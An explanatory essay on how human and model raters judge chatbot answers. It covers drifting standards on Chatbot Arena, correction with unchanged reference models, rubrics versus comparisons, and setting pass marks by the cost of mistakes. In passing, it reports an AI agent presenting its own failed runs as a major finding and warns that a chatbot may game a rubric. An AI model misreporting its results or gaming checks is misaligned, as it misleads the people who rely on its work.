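If half of a panel accepted a reference answer last year, that answer marks the border of acceptability today only if people would still accept it half the time. Evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests they might not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied how visitors to the site judged unchanged language models between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors increasingly rejected both of the answers they were comparing. But when they chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start.

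### Judging the same models for 15 months

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes it has, because companies can change the model behind a product name. But someone who has grown used to better answers might make the same complaint about an unchanged chatbot. To tell these apart, researchers need people to judge the same model over a long period without knowing which model it is.

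Arena had collected such judgments by accident. Its visitors vote before they learn which models they are comparing, and can reject both answers by voting "both are bad". Many of the models were fixed versions, either dated releases that companies say will not change or models anyone can download. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing model, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

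They compared each pair only with itself. Otherwise, the arrival of better models would have lowered the share of rejections and hidden any rise in people's standards. They describe a vote using the perceived quality of the two answers, q₁ and q₂, and the voter's acceptance threshold, r. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

which means that even the better answer falls short. Suppose a voter perceives the answers as worth 4 and 6. With a threshold of 5, the voter picks the second answer. With a threshold of 7, the voter rejects both, although the second is still better. Unlike Rho and Lee's formula for the reject option, this rule doesn't make rejection less likely when a bad answer appears next to a copy of itself.

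### More rejections, the same preferences

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Ties hardly changed, so the extra rejections replaced votes for one of the answers:

| | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
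| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of wins | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

A rising threshold can leave the last row unchanged. Suppose 63 of 100 votes pick a winner, and the stronger model gets 42 of these, or two-thirds. If 15 of the 63 later become rejections, including 10 that went to the stronger model, it wins 32 of the remaining 48, which is still two-thirds. The threshold rule doesn't guarantee this, because the votes that become rejections come from comparisons where both answers were weak, and the stronger model's advantage may have been larger or smaller in those comparisons.

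The rise is also visible without any statistical model. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of votes rejecting both answers rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. A developer who allowed a rejection rate of at most 20% would have passed these pairs as a group in the first period and failed them in the second.

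The monthly figure of 1.71 points is probably too high for the whole period. Chen and colleagues' month-by-month estimates show a total rise of 17.8 points over 15 months, or about 1.2 a month. Even that total includes a jump of 8.7 points around 7 August 2024, when traffic surged and a new top-rated model arrived. Without the final week, the monthly estimate falls from 1.71 to 1.56.

The rise seems to come both from existing voters becoming harsher and from newcomers arriving with higher standards. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. A newcomer's first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject a given pair for each month later that it was cast.

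The strength of the better model in a voter's previous comparison had no detectable effect on how harshly they judged the next one. When the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, a stronger previous model was followed by slightly fewer rejections. This fits adaptation-level theory if people's neutral point reflects months of experience, because one more answer would barely move it. But the researchers didn't know which other AI systems each voter had used, so they couldn't test whether experience with better models caused the rise.

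Across the whole site, models improved but visitors judged them more harshly, so the share of votes rejecting both answers stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### Did the voters change, or the questions?

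Harder questions could produce much the same pattern. If people learn what chatbots can do and start to ask harder questions, both models in a pair will fail more often, but the stronger one may still win two-thirds of the votes that have a winner. The steady preferences therefore don't prove that standards rose.

Chen and colleagues checked this by adjusting for labels of each request's difficulty and content, as well as its language and the length of the conversation. A language model had assigned the difficulty labels by the same criteria throughout. After these adjustments, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. For easy, single-turn requests in English, it was 1.30. But the data didn't include the text of the requests, and the labels may miss a lot. For example, a short riddle designed to trip up chatbots might count as easy.

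The researchers also calculated how much the unrecorded differences between requests would have to matter to explain the whole rise. Under a common assumption, they would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones. The recorded features explained about 2% of the variation in votes. If a complete description of the requests could explain 10%, the unrecorded differences would have to matter only 2.7 times as much as the recorded ones. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain the entire rise, but they could account for part of it.

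The way requests are labeled can also change over time. LMArena reported a substantial increase in hard and coding requests in 2025, after Chen and colleagues' data end, but it had also changed the language model that labels them. In a test, the new model correctly labeled 60% of hard requests, compared with 49% for the old one, so some of the apparent increase may come from better labeling.

Another possibility is that companies ran the unchanged models differently, for example with new hidden instructions or a lower limit on the length of answers. Rejections rose by 1.41 points a month for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, by 2.12 for pairs of downloadable models, and by 1.16 for pairs in which both models' answers stayed about the same length. Only 8 of the 40 models checked met this last condition, and their answers could still have become worse without changing length.

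Arena's page also changed. The researchers found 56 changes to its code and measured the trend only within the periods between them, so that a sudden jump at a redesign wouldn't count. They found a rise of 1.03 points a month. When they divided the periods only at the eleven largest changes, the rise was 2.61 points a month. Both estimates support a rise, but its size is uncertain.

The site identifies voters by network address, which weakens the evidence that individual voters became harsher. People in an office or university may share one address, and new people may start using it. Later newcomers may also differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to their experience of AI. But these changes in who was voting could fully explain the results only if harsher people both joined the site later and replaced milder people at the same addresses.

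The data for 2023 are also thin, since 92% of the votes on unchanged pairs date from 2024. The typical vote involved a pair that the site tested for only about two months, so the main estimate combines many short, overlapping comparisons. For the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

Preferences weren't steady in those early months either. The stronger model's share of wins fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level before partly recovering, and it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level from December 2023 onward. The drop may be due to chance, since there were few votes on a small set of early models. Alternatively, voters may have become worse at telling models apart, or the stronger models may have lost some of their advantage on newer requests. The evidence that standards moved while preferences stayed steady is strong only from December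 2023 onward.

Even if the voters did change, they may not have raised their thresholds. Suppose a voter with a threshold of 5 sees an answer with an invented citation. In 2023 the voter doesn't check the citation and thinks the answer is worth 6. By 2024 the voter has learned to check and thinks it is worth 4. The voter now rejects the answer, though the threshold is still 5. Arena's votes don't show whether voters raised their thresholds or checked answers more closely, and Chen and colleagues call both changes "pickier".

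One proposed test uses answers with known flaws to distinguish closer scrutiny from a higher threshold for acceptability. If raters found more of the flaws than before, they would be scrutinizing the answers more closely. If they found the same flaws but rejected more answers, their threshold would have risen.

### Correcting the drift with unchanged references

A developer can correct for drift without knowing its cause, as long as it affects all models alike. The method is to keep some unchanged models in the test and measure how verdicts on them move. Suppose voters reject both answers this often:

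| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reference pairs | 15% | 23% | +8 points |
| The developer's chatbot against a fixed opponent | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| The same chatbot, corrected to January's standard | 20% | 17% | −3 points |

By January's standard, the chatbot improved by 3 points, even though rejections rose by 5 points. If it hadn't changed, rejections should have risen by 8 points, as they did for the reference pairs. The opponent has to stay the same because voters reject both answers only when the opponent's answer is bad too.

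Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 had a significant rise in rejections, and the average trend was +1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was +0.19, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

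This is good evidence that the correction works, but it doesn't show that people's standards caused the drift. Harder requests would also affect most models at once, and the correction would remove that effect too.

A correction based on one model wouldn't remove a change that helps some models and hurts others. In 2025 LMArena introduced a page that lets visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that see an earlier answer. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. A correction based on Claude could therefore make Gemini's results less accurate.

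Subtracting percentage points can also mislead when the reference pairs and the chatbot have very different rejection rates. Suppose the perceived quality of the better answer follows a bell curve, and every voter's threshold rises by 0.3 standard deviations. A rejection rate of 15% would rise to 23%, but a rate of 2% would rise only to 4%, and a rate of 50% would rise to 62%. If the references started at 15% and the chatbot at 2%, subtracting the references' 8-point rise from the chatbot's new rate of 4% would give −4%. It is safer to choose references with rejection rates similar to the chatbot's, or to convert the percentages to positions on the bell curve before subtracting. In Arena's data the simpler method worked well, perhaps because the rates were fairly similar. The weakest third of pairs averaged 20.4% and the strongest third 14.5%, and both rose by about 1.7 points a month.

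A developer could check whether raters' standards have shifted by showing them the same saved requests and borderline answers every few months. If the share of raters accepting an answer fell from 50% to 40%, the change would have to come from the raters or the way they were working, since the request and answer would be the same. Rating an unchanged model's new answers is a less strict check because the new requests may be harder than the old ones.

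### When clear cases become rare

Laboratory experiments offer one possible explanation for rising standards. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students this share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mix didn't change.

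The same thing happened with a more complex judgment. People acting as members of an ethics board reviewed 240 research proposals, and when clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If clearly bad chatbot answers become rare as models improve, raters may begin to call mediocre answers bad.

Warning people about the change didn't prevent the shift in their judgments of the dots. Asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent didn't prevent it either, although the estimated shift was about 30% smaller than with neither the request nor the offer. Telling raters to keep their standards constant is therefore unlikely to be enough.

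Range-frequency theory predicts this shift, because an ambiguous item ranks closer to the bad end of a batch when most of the worse items are gone. Albrecht and Spektor note in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that in later experiments by Levari, the effect shrank or disappeared when the category that became rarer also widened in range. A developer could test whether including a few extremely bad answers in each batch helps raters keep the same standard.

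The effect is less consistent when people have a clearer standard to apply. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal white blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, neither group significantly changed its criterion without feedback. When people were told after each image whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, which is the opposite of the usual effect. This is probably because most mistakes are false alarms when abnormal cells are rare, so people learn from the feedback to call fewer cells abnormal.

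Lyu and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that categories widen most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the category is and have no clear standard. Someone rating whether a chatbot's advice is helpful enough may be in this position, but the effect should be weaker for someone checking whether a date is correct.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two successful replications with colors. It also reports that changing the mix of colors altered how similar they looked to people who weren't categorizing them, so the change may affect perception as well as the category boundary. But Lukas Röseler wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page in March 2026 that a student's attempt to replicate the original dot experiment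 online had failed.

Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, also found no significant effect when 201 women judged whether pictures of bodies were overweight, although the original study of 419 women had found one. The null result is weak evidence against the effect, because both studies showed few bodies in the ambiguous range where judgments were most likely to shift.

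These experiments took place in a single session, whereas Arena's verdicts changed over many months. They show that a category can widen when clear cases become rare, but not that this happened on Arena.

### When ratings rise instead

Raters can also become more generous. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labor market where employers rate the people they hire. The share of workers who received a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The workers may have improved, but employers also gave higher scores when they used the same words. Those who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. By comparing scores with written comments, the researchers estimated that more than half of the overall rise was inflation.

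For a time, the site also collected private ratings from employers, which neither workers nor future employers could see. These fell while the public ratings of the same jobs rose. After ten months the site began to publish averages of them, and the private ratings started rising too, although the written comments hardly changed.

Filippas and colleagues think employers didn't want to harm workers. As five stars became normal, four stars did more damage, so employers became reluctant to give even four. Arena's voters have little such reason to be generous, because they are rating anonymous models rather than workers. Paid raters might be generous for other reasons, for example if they have to write an explanation every time they reject an answer.

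Rewording the scale can slow rating inflation. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) tested new rating questions on an online labor market and found no discernible inflation during the test. Clients who gave many ratings did become more generous, by as much as a full point after 100 ratings, but a steady supply of new clients should keep the average down. On Arena, new raters wouldn't have restored the old standard, because those who joined later were harsher from the start.

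### When should the standard move?

Levari and colleagues contrast a case where a standard should depend on what else is available with one where it shouldn't. A shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime is rare.

Some standards for chatbots depend on the alternatives. It is reasonable to reject a vague summary of a contract once another chatbot can explain the important clauses, even if that summary would have been useful when nothing better existed. A developer deciding what to release today should usually want raters to apply today's standard. But a dangerous drug dose is unacceptable and a correct date is correct no matter how other chatbots answer.

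A developer who wants to know whether an update damaged a chatbot needs raters to apply the same standard before and after it. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting two measures, one of current satisfaction and one that uses unchanged references to keep the standard fixed. They also advise recording the date of each absolute verdict, because a training set that pools labels from 2023 and 2024 may contain two standards.

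Not knowing why Arena's voters became pickier makes it harder to choose between the two measures. If voters only wanted more from the same answers, correcting their votes to the 2023 standard would show how a chatbot had changed. But if they had learned to notice invented citations, the same correction would count some bad answers as acceptable because people in 2023 hadn't spotted the mistakes.

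## Are verdicts against a written standard more trustworthy than comparisons?

Raters who use their own sense of what is good enough may change that standard over time, as visitors to Chatbot Arena perhaps did. A developer can write the standard down instead. For answers about rental deposits, raters could use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives the deadline for returning the deposit" and "invents no laws", and award a point for each criterion an answer meets. The developer must then choose a pass mark, the score an answer needs before users can see it. Examiners have studied how to set pass marks for decades, sometimes using comparisons.

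### How examiners set a pass mark

William Angoff, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described a popular method for setting a pass mark in 1971 and credited the idea to a colleague, Ledyard Tucker. A panel of experts imagines candidates who are only just competent. For each question, every expert estimates what share of these candidates would answer correctly, and the sum of the shares is the score such a candidate should get. An expert who estimates 90%, 60% and 40% for a three-question test would set the pass mark at 1.9. The panel averages its members' totals to get the final pass mark.

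A developer could do the same with a rubric. The panel might expect 95% of barely acceptable answers about deposits to give the right deadline, but only half to mention the free dispute service. If the estimates for ten criteria add up to 7.4, an answer needs 8 points to pass.

Experts find these estimates hard to make. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake asked 26 teachers to predict how their own students would do on each question of a district science test. The teachers were not very accurate about the whole group, and even less accurate about borderline students.

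Panels that set exam pass marks often look at how real candidates did before they settle on their estimates. In 2009, Brian Clauser and colleagues tested the effect of this on experts setting a standard for a medical licensing exam. The experts saw real results for some questions and altered results for others, and changed their estimates substantially in both cases. A pass mark that follows past results this closely is partly a relative standard, because it depends on how candidates usually perform as well as on what a doctor needs to know.

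The pass mark also depends on the method used to set it. In 1989, Richard Jaeger reviewed studies that had applied different methods to the same test and found little consistency between the resulting pass marks. A pass mark still has an advantage over a private threshold because people can see it and argue about it.

### Carrying a pass mark over to a new exam

Comparisons can help set an exam's pass mark when the questions change from one year to the next. Suppose last year's pass mark was 50. Judges look at pairs of exam scripts, one from each year with the marks hidden, and choose the better of the two. The Bradley–Terry model then uses these choices to place all the scripts on one scale. If this year's scripts with 54 marks are as good as last year's with 50, this year's pass mark should be 54. This works only because someone had already decided which of last year's scripts should pass.

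Rankings built from judges' comparisons can be very consistent. San Verhavert and colleagues reviewed 49 assessments in 2019 and found that a reliability of 0.70 (where 1 is perfect) required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. But some reliability figures in this field are too high. Many projects use software that uses earlier results to pick closely matched pairs, and Tom Bramley showed in 2015 that this can produce high reliability figures even when simulated judges choose at random.

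Judges also struggle to allow for the difficulty of the questions. Frances Good and Michael Cresswell reported in 1988 that examiners tended to give better grades to candidates who took an easy paper than to equally able candidates who took a hard one. Raters would face the same problem if they compared an answer to a new request with a borderline answer to an old one. A complete answer to an easy question can look better than a partial answer to a hard question, even if only the partial answer is useful.

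### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rubrics against comparisons for AI outputs. In it, 51 practicing lawyers judged documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favor or preparing questions for jurors. The model wrote at three levels of quality, under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer took three documents, one from each level, and either scored them with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task.

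| | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality document favored, per pair | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The difference looks much larger in the second row because it pools the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task. If 17 people each choose correctly 67% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each chooses correctly 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 63% of the time. Pooling turned a modest advantage in single judgments into an almost perfect ranking, but a single lawyer's comparison was still wrong a third of the time.

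Length may explain much of the comparisons' advantage. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to the overall figure, removing it would leave a success rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. This estimate is rough because the rubric scores may also partly reflect length. Lawyers may also have had good reason to prefer long documents, since a thorough analysis takes more words.

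Other studies also support using comparisons for ranking. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. On average, they were faster and agreed more when they compared than when they rated. The painting experts whom Zhao and colleagues studied also agreed more when comparing, though their comparisons took much longer in total.

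But comparisons are designed for ranking documents. Nobody in the legal study set a pass mark or said which documents a law firm could send to a client, so the results don't show which method is better at finding acceptable work. A method that ranks poorly can still be useful for that. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, such as whether they covered a particular point, about three-quarters of the results were ties. Ties are a weakness in a ranking, but if the criteria are minimum requirements, two documents that both meet them should get the same mark.

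The rubrics may also have been a poor match for this experiment. They were written to check for specific legal content, while the instructions to Claude varied broader qualities such as nuance and willingness to take a position. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a different rubric might have worked better.

### Grading an answer with another one in view

A rater can see two answers side by side and still grade each one against a written standard. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested whether grading this way helps language models that act as judges. Their dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers had graded each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone, and the researchers prompted eight models to reproduce those grades using the same kind of rubric.

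The researchers compared judges who saw one answer at a time with judges who also got some help. They measured how well the judges matched the human grades (Macro-F1, where 100 is perfect) and how often the judges' grades agreed with people's about which answer was better or whether they tied. These are the average gains:

| Help given to the judge | Matching the grades | Getting the better answer right |
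|---|---|---|
| Three graded examples | +4 points | +0.2 points |
| The other answer to the same request | +9 points | +15 points |

The examples worked like the anchors from audio tests. They helped the judges use the five grades as people did, but hardly helped them tell which answer was better. Seeing the other answer helped with both. Replacing bare labels with a detailed rubric also made more difference to judges who saw one answer (4.3 points on matching the grades) than to judges who saw two (about 1 point).

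This doesn't show that grades given side by side are closer to an absolute standard. The human graders had also seen both answers together. If a weak second answer led them to grade the first more generously, a model that saw the same pair could inflate its grade in the same way and be scored as more accurate. A fairer test would compare both kinds of judge with grades from people who had seen each answer alone. Even when grading side by side, the best judge scored only 38.5 out of 100 for agreement with the human grades.

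Two years before the legal study, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) collected both kinds of judgment for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two answers to each request on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and by how much. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons therefore revealed differences that were too small for the rating scale to capture.

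The high correlation partly reflects the design, since people who have just scored two answers 2 and 4 are likely to prefer the second. The annotators also agreed less than the published data suggest. Their raw preferences had an agreement score of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues dropped outlying votes and removed requests on which people disagreed or had no clear preference. Such filtering can give a reward model cleaner examples to learn from, but the higher score doesn't mean people agreed more.

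Wang and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness ratings, on preferences, and on both, then tested how often they picked the better of two answers. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, the best trained only on preferences scored 92.7, and one trained on ratings and then preferences scored 93.7 (94.1 after a further adjustment). The two kinds of judgment were about equally useful for this task, and slightly more useful together. The test included only pairs, so it did not measure whether the models could tell if an answer was good enough.

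### When people can't rank acceptable answers

For some qualities, people find it easier to give a verdict than a preference. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to create everyday conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Language models then suggested the next line, and five people judged each suggestion. Paid pilot studies had tested several ways of asking whether a suggestion was reasonable, including comparisons. Participants struggled to rank reasonable suggestions consistently, so the final version of the question asked only for a yes or no.

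The researchers suggest that people see reasonableness as an absolute quality, because a reply either makes sense at that point in the conversation or it doesn't. They give no figures from the pilots, so it's unclear how much worse the comparisons were. Still, the explanation is plausible and fits the ties in the legal study. If two replies both make sense, a forced choice between them will depend on something else, such as their length or tone.

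A yes-or-no question about whether a reply is reasonable also sets a low bar. When a customer asks for help choosing a car, "What size are you looking for?" is a reasonable reply, but so are hundreds of others, some much more helpful. The developer has to choose a question that gets a "yes" only when the reply meets the standard the decision requires.

### The same criteria, different scores

Writing a standard down doesn't ensure that everyone applies it the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) gave trained people and two language models the same definitions for scoring 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents. In the telecom conversations, people and models nearly agreed on how efficiently the agent used its turns. But people's scores for the safety of actions that can't be undone were four to six times as high as the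 models'.

For one version of the agent, the human score for this kind of safety was 0.978 and GPT-4.1's was about 0.18. A developer with a pass mark of 0.5 would have approved the agent on the human score and rejected it on GPT-4.1's. The main comparison used only one person's scores, but the other two annotators also gave this version high safety scores (0.865 and 0.876). The gap was much smaller in retail conversations, where people's scores were 1.2 to 1.8 times the models', so multiplying every model score by the same number wouldn't correct for it.

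A pass mark set by people should therefore apply only to scores that people gave. If a model grades the outputs, someone has to check how its scores correspond to human verdicts, and repeat the check for each new kind of task.

### First place can still be a fail

Higher agreement and faster judgments are good reasons to use comparisons for ranking, but agreement doesn't show that a verdict is right. Yang and colleagues note that raters can agree because they all respond to the same superficial feature, such as length. Even if raters agree on a ranking for good reasons, every item in it may be unacceptable.

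A model can outrank others and still fall short of a workplace standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

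The index comes from benchmark scores rather than people's comparisons, but like those comparisons, it has no point that marks where a model becomes good enough to do a job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that in an earlier round in October, each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks. Every model got about the same information as a new employee, its own workspace and no human help.

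*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October, with their work meeting an average of 65% of rubric items. Only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task, so "a 65% score is still a failed task". In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Good charts and clear writing elsewhere in the report wouldn't make up for that error.

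Requiring an answer to pass every item protects against accepting one that has a high total score but a serious error. It also makes the verdict sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten items and a grader judges each one correctly 95% of the time. A flawless answer would then pass all ten only 60% of the time, because 0.95 to the 10th power is 0.60. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring only the most important items, such as correct facts, and adding up the scores on the rest.

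Epoch's result also depends on which tasks were in the test. Before the October results came out, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep dropping tasks once models can do them, the models' failure on every remaining task is weak evidence of how much of the work AI can do. Epoch's decision to start using the model's charts is probably the best evidence in the study that some of the model's work was good enough.

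Another benchmark, Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, combines both kinds of judgment to test models on office work. It uses pass-or-fail checks for whether a model followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions, and comparisons with another model's work for how rigorous the analysis is and how professional it looks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 came first when the benchmark appeared in 2026, but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Someone who saw only the ranking would have known which model to choose but not that its work would almost always need correcting.

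### Who decides what is acceptable?

In Epoch's test, the people who do the work set the standard. They know what a good research report needs, but they may be harder to please than its readers, and they have an interest in whether a machine can replace them. A client can instead judge whether the work is worth paying for. For the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, Scale AI reported that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects successfully. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% had quality below the professional standard a client would accept.

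Clients can miss faults that experts would notice. A tenant may be happy with a clear answer about a deposit even if it cites an invented law, while a lawyer would reject it. But the lawyer may approve an accurate answer that the tenant can't follow. A developer could have lawyers judge the law and tenants judge the clarity, and require an answer to pass both. Splitting the judgments this way also makes disagreements easier to interpret, because it separates differences in knowledge from differences in what people want.

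Even actual use is an imperfect standard. People may use a poor answer because they don't notice its mistakes, or reject a good one because they distrust AI. An editor may also accept a rough draft that takes ten minutes to fix but would be unacceptable if it went straight to the public. The written standard should therefore state who will use the output and whether anyone will check it first.

### Setting the pass mark by the cost of mistakes

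Once a developer knows how often answers with a given score are acceptable, the pass mark should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an answer is acceptable, A the cost of releasing a bad answer and R the cost of withholding a good one. Releasing the answer costs (1 − p) × A on average, and withholding it costs p × R. Releasing is cheaper when

p > A / (A + R)

This formula lets a developer place the criterion of signal detection theory deliberately instead of leaving it to each rater.

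Suppose a bad answer about a deposit costs a tenant $90 on average, and withholding a good answer costs $10 because a human adviser has to reply instead. The developer should release an answer if it has more than a 90% chance of being acceptable, since 90 / (90 + 10) is 0.9. To find the matching rubric score, a panel of lawyers and tenants checks 1,000 answers, 200 at each of five score levels:

| Rubric score | Acceptable answers out of 200 | Total cost if this is the pass mark |
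|---|---|---|
| 6 or below | 60 (30%) | $21,960 |
| 7 | 140 (70%) | $9,960 |
| 8 | 170 (85%) | $5,960 |
| 9 | 188 (94%) | $4,960 |
| 10 | 198 (99%) | $5,760 |

With a pass mark of 9, the developer releases 14 bad answers, which cost $1,260, and withholds 370 good ones, which cost $3,700. The total of $4,960 is the lowest in the table, and 9 is also the lowest score at which more than 90% of answers are acceptable. If advisers were scarce and withholding a good answer cost $30, an answer would need only a 75% chance of being acceptable to justify releasing it, and the best pass mark would be 8.

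The middle column depends on the panel's decisions about whether each answer was good enough, which neither comparisons nor the rubric alone could provide. The rubric made it possible to apply those decisions to answers the panel hadn't seen. The panel should repeat the check when the chatbot changes, because a chatbot trained to score well on the rubric may learn to mention every required point without getting the details right. A score of 9 might then mean a 70% chance of being acceptable instead of 94%.

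The result also depends on whose costs the developer counts. In this example, the tenant loses the $90 and the developer pays the adviser's $10. If a bad answer cost the developer only $1 in lost business, a developer who ignored the tenant's loss would release any answer with more than a 9% chance of being acceptable. That would include every answer in the table, even those scoring 6 or below, most of which are bad.
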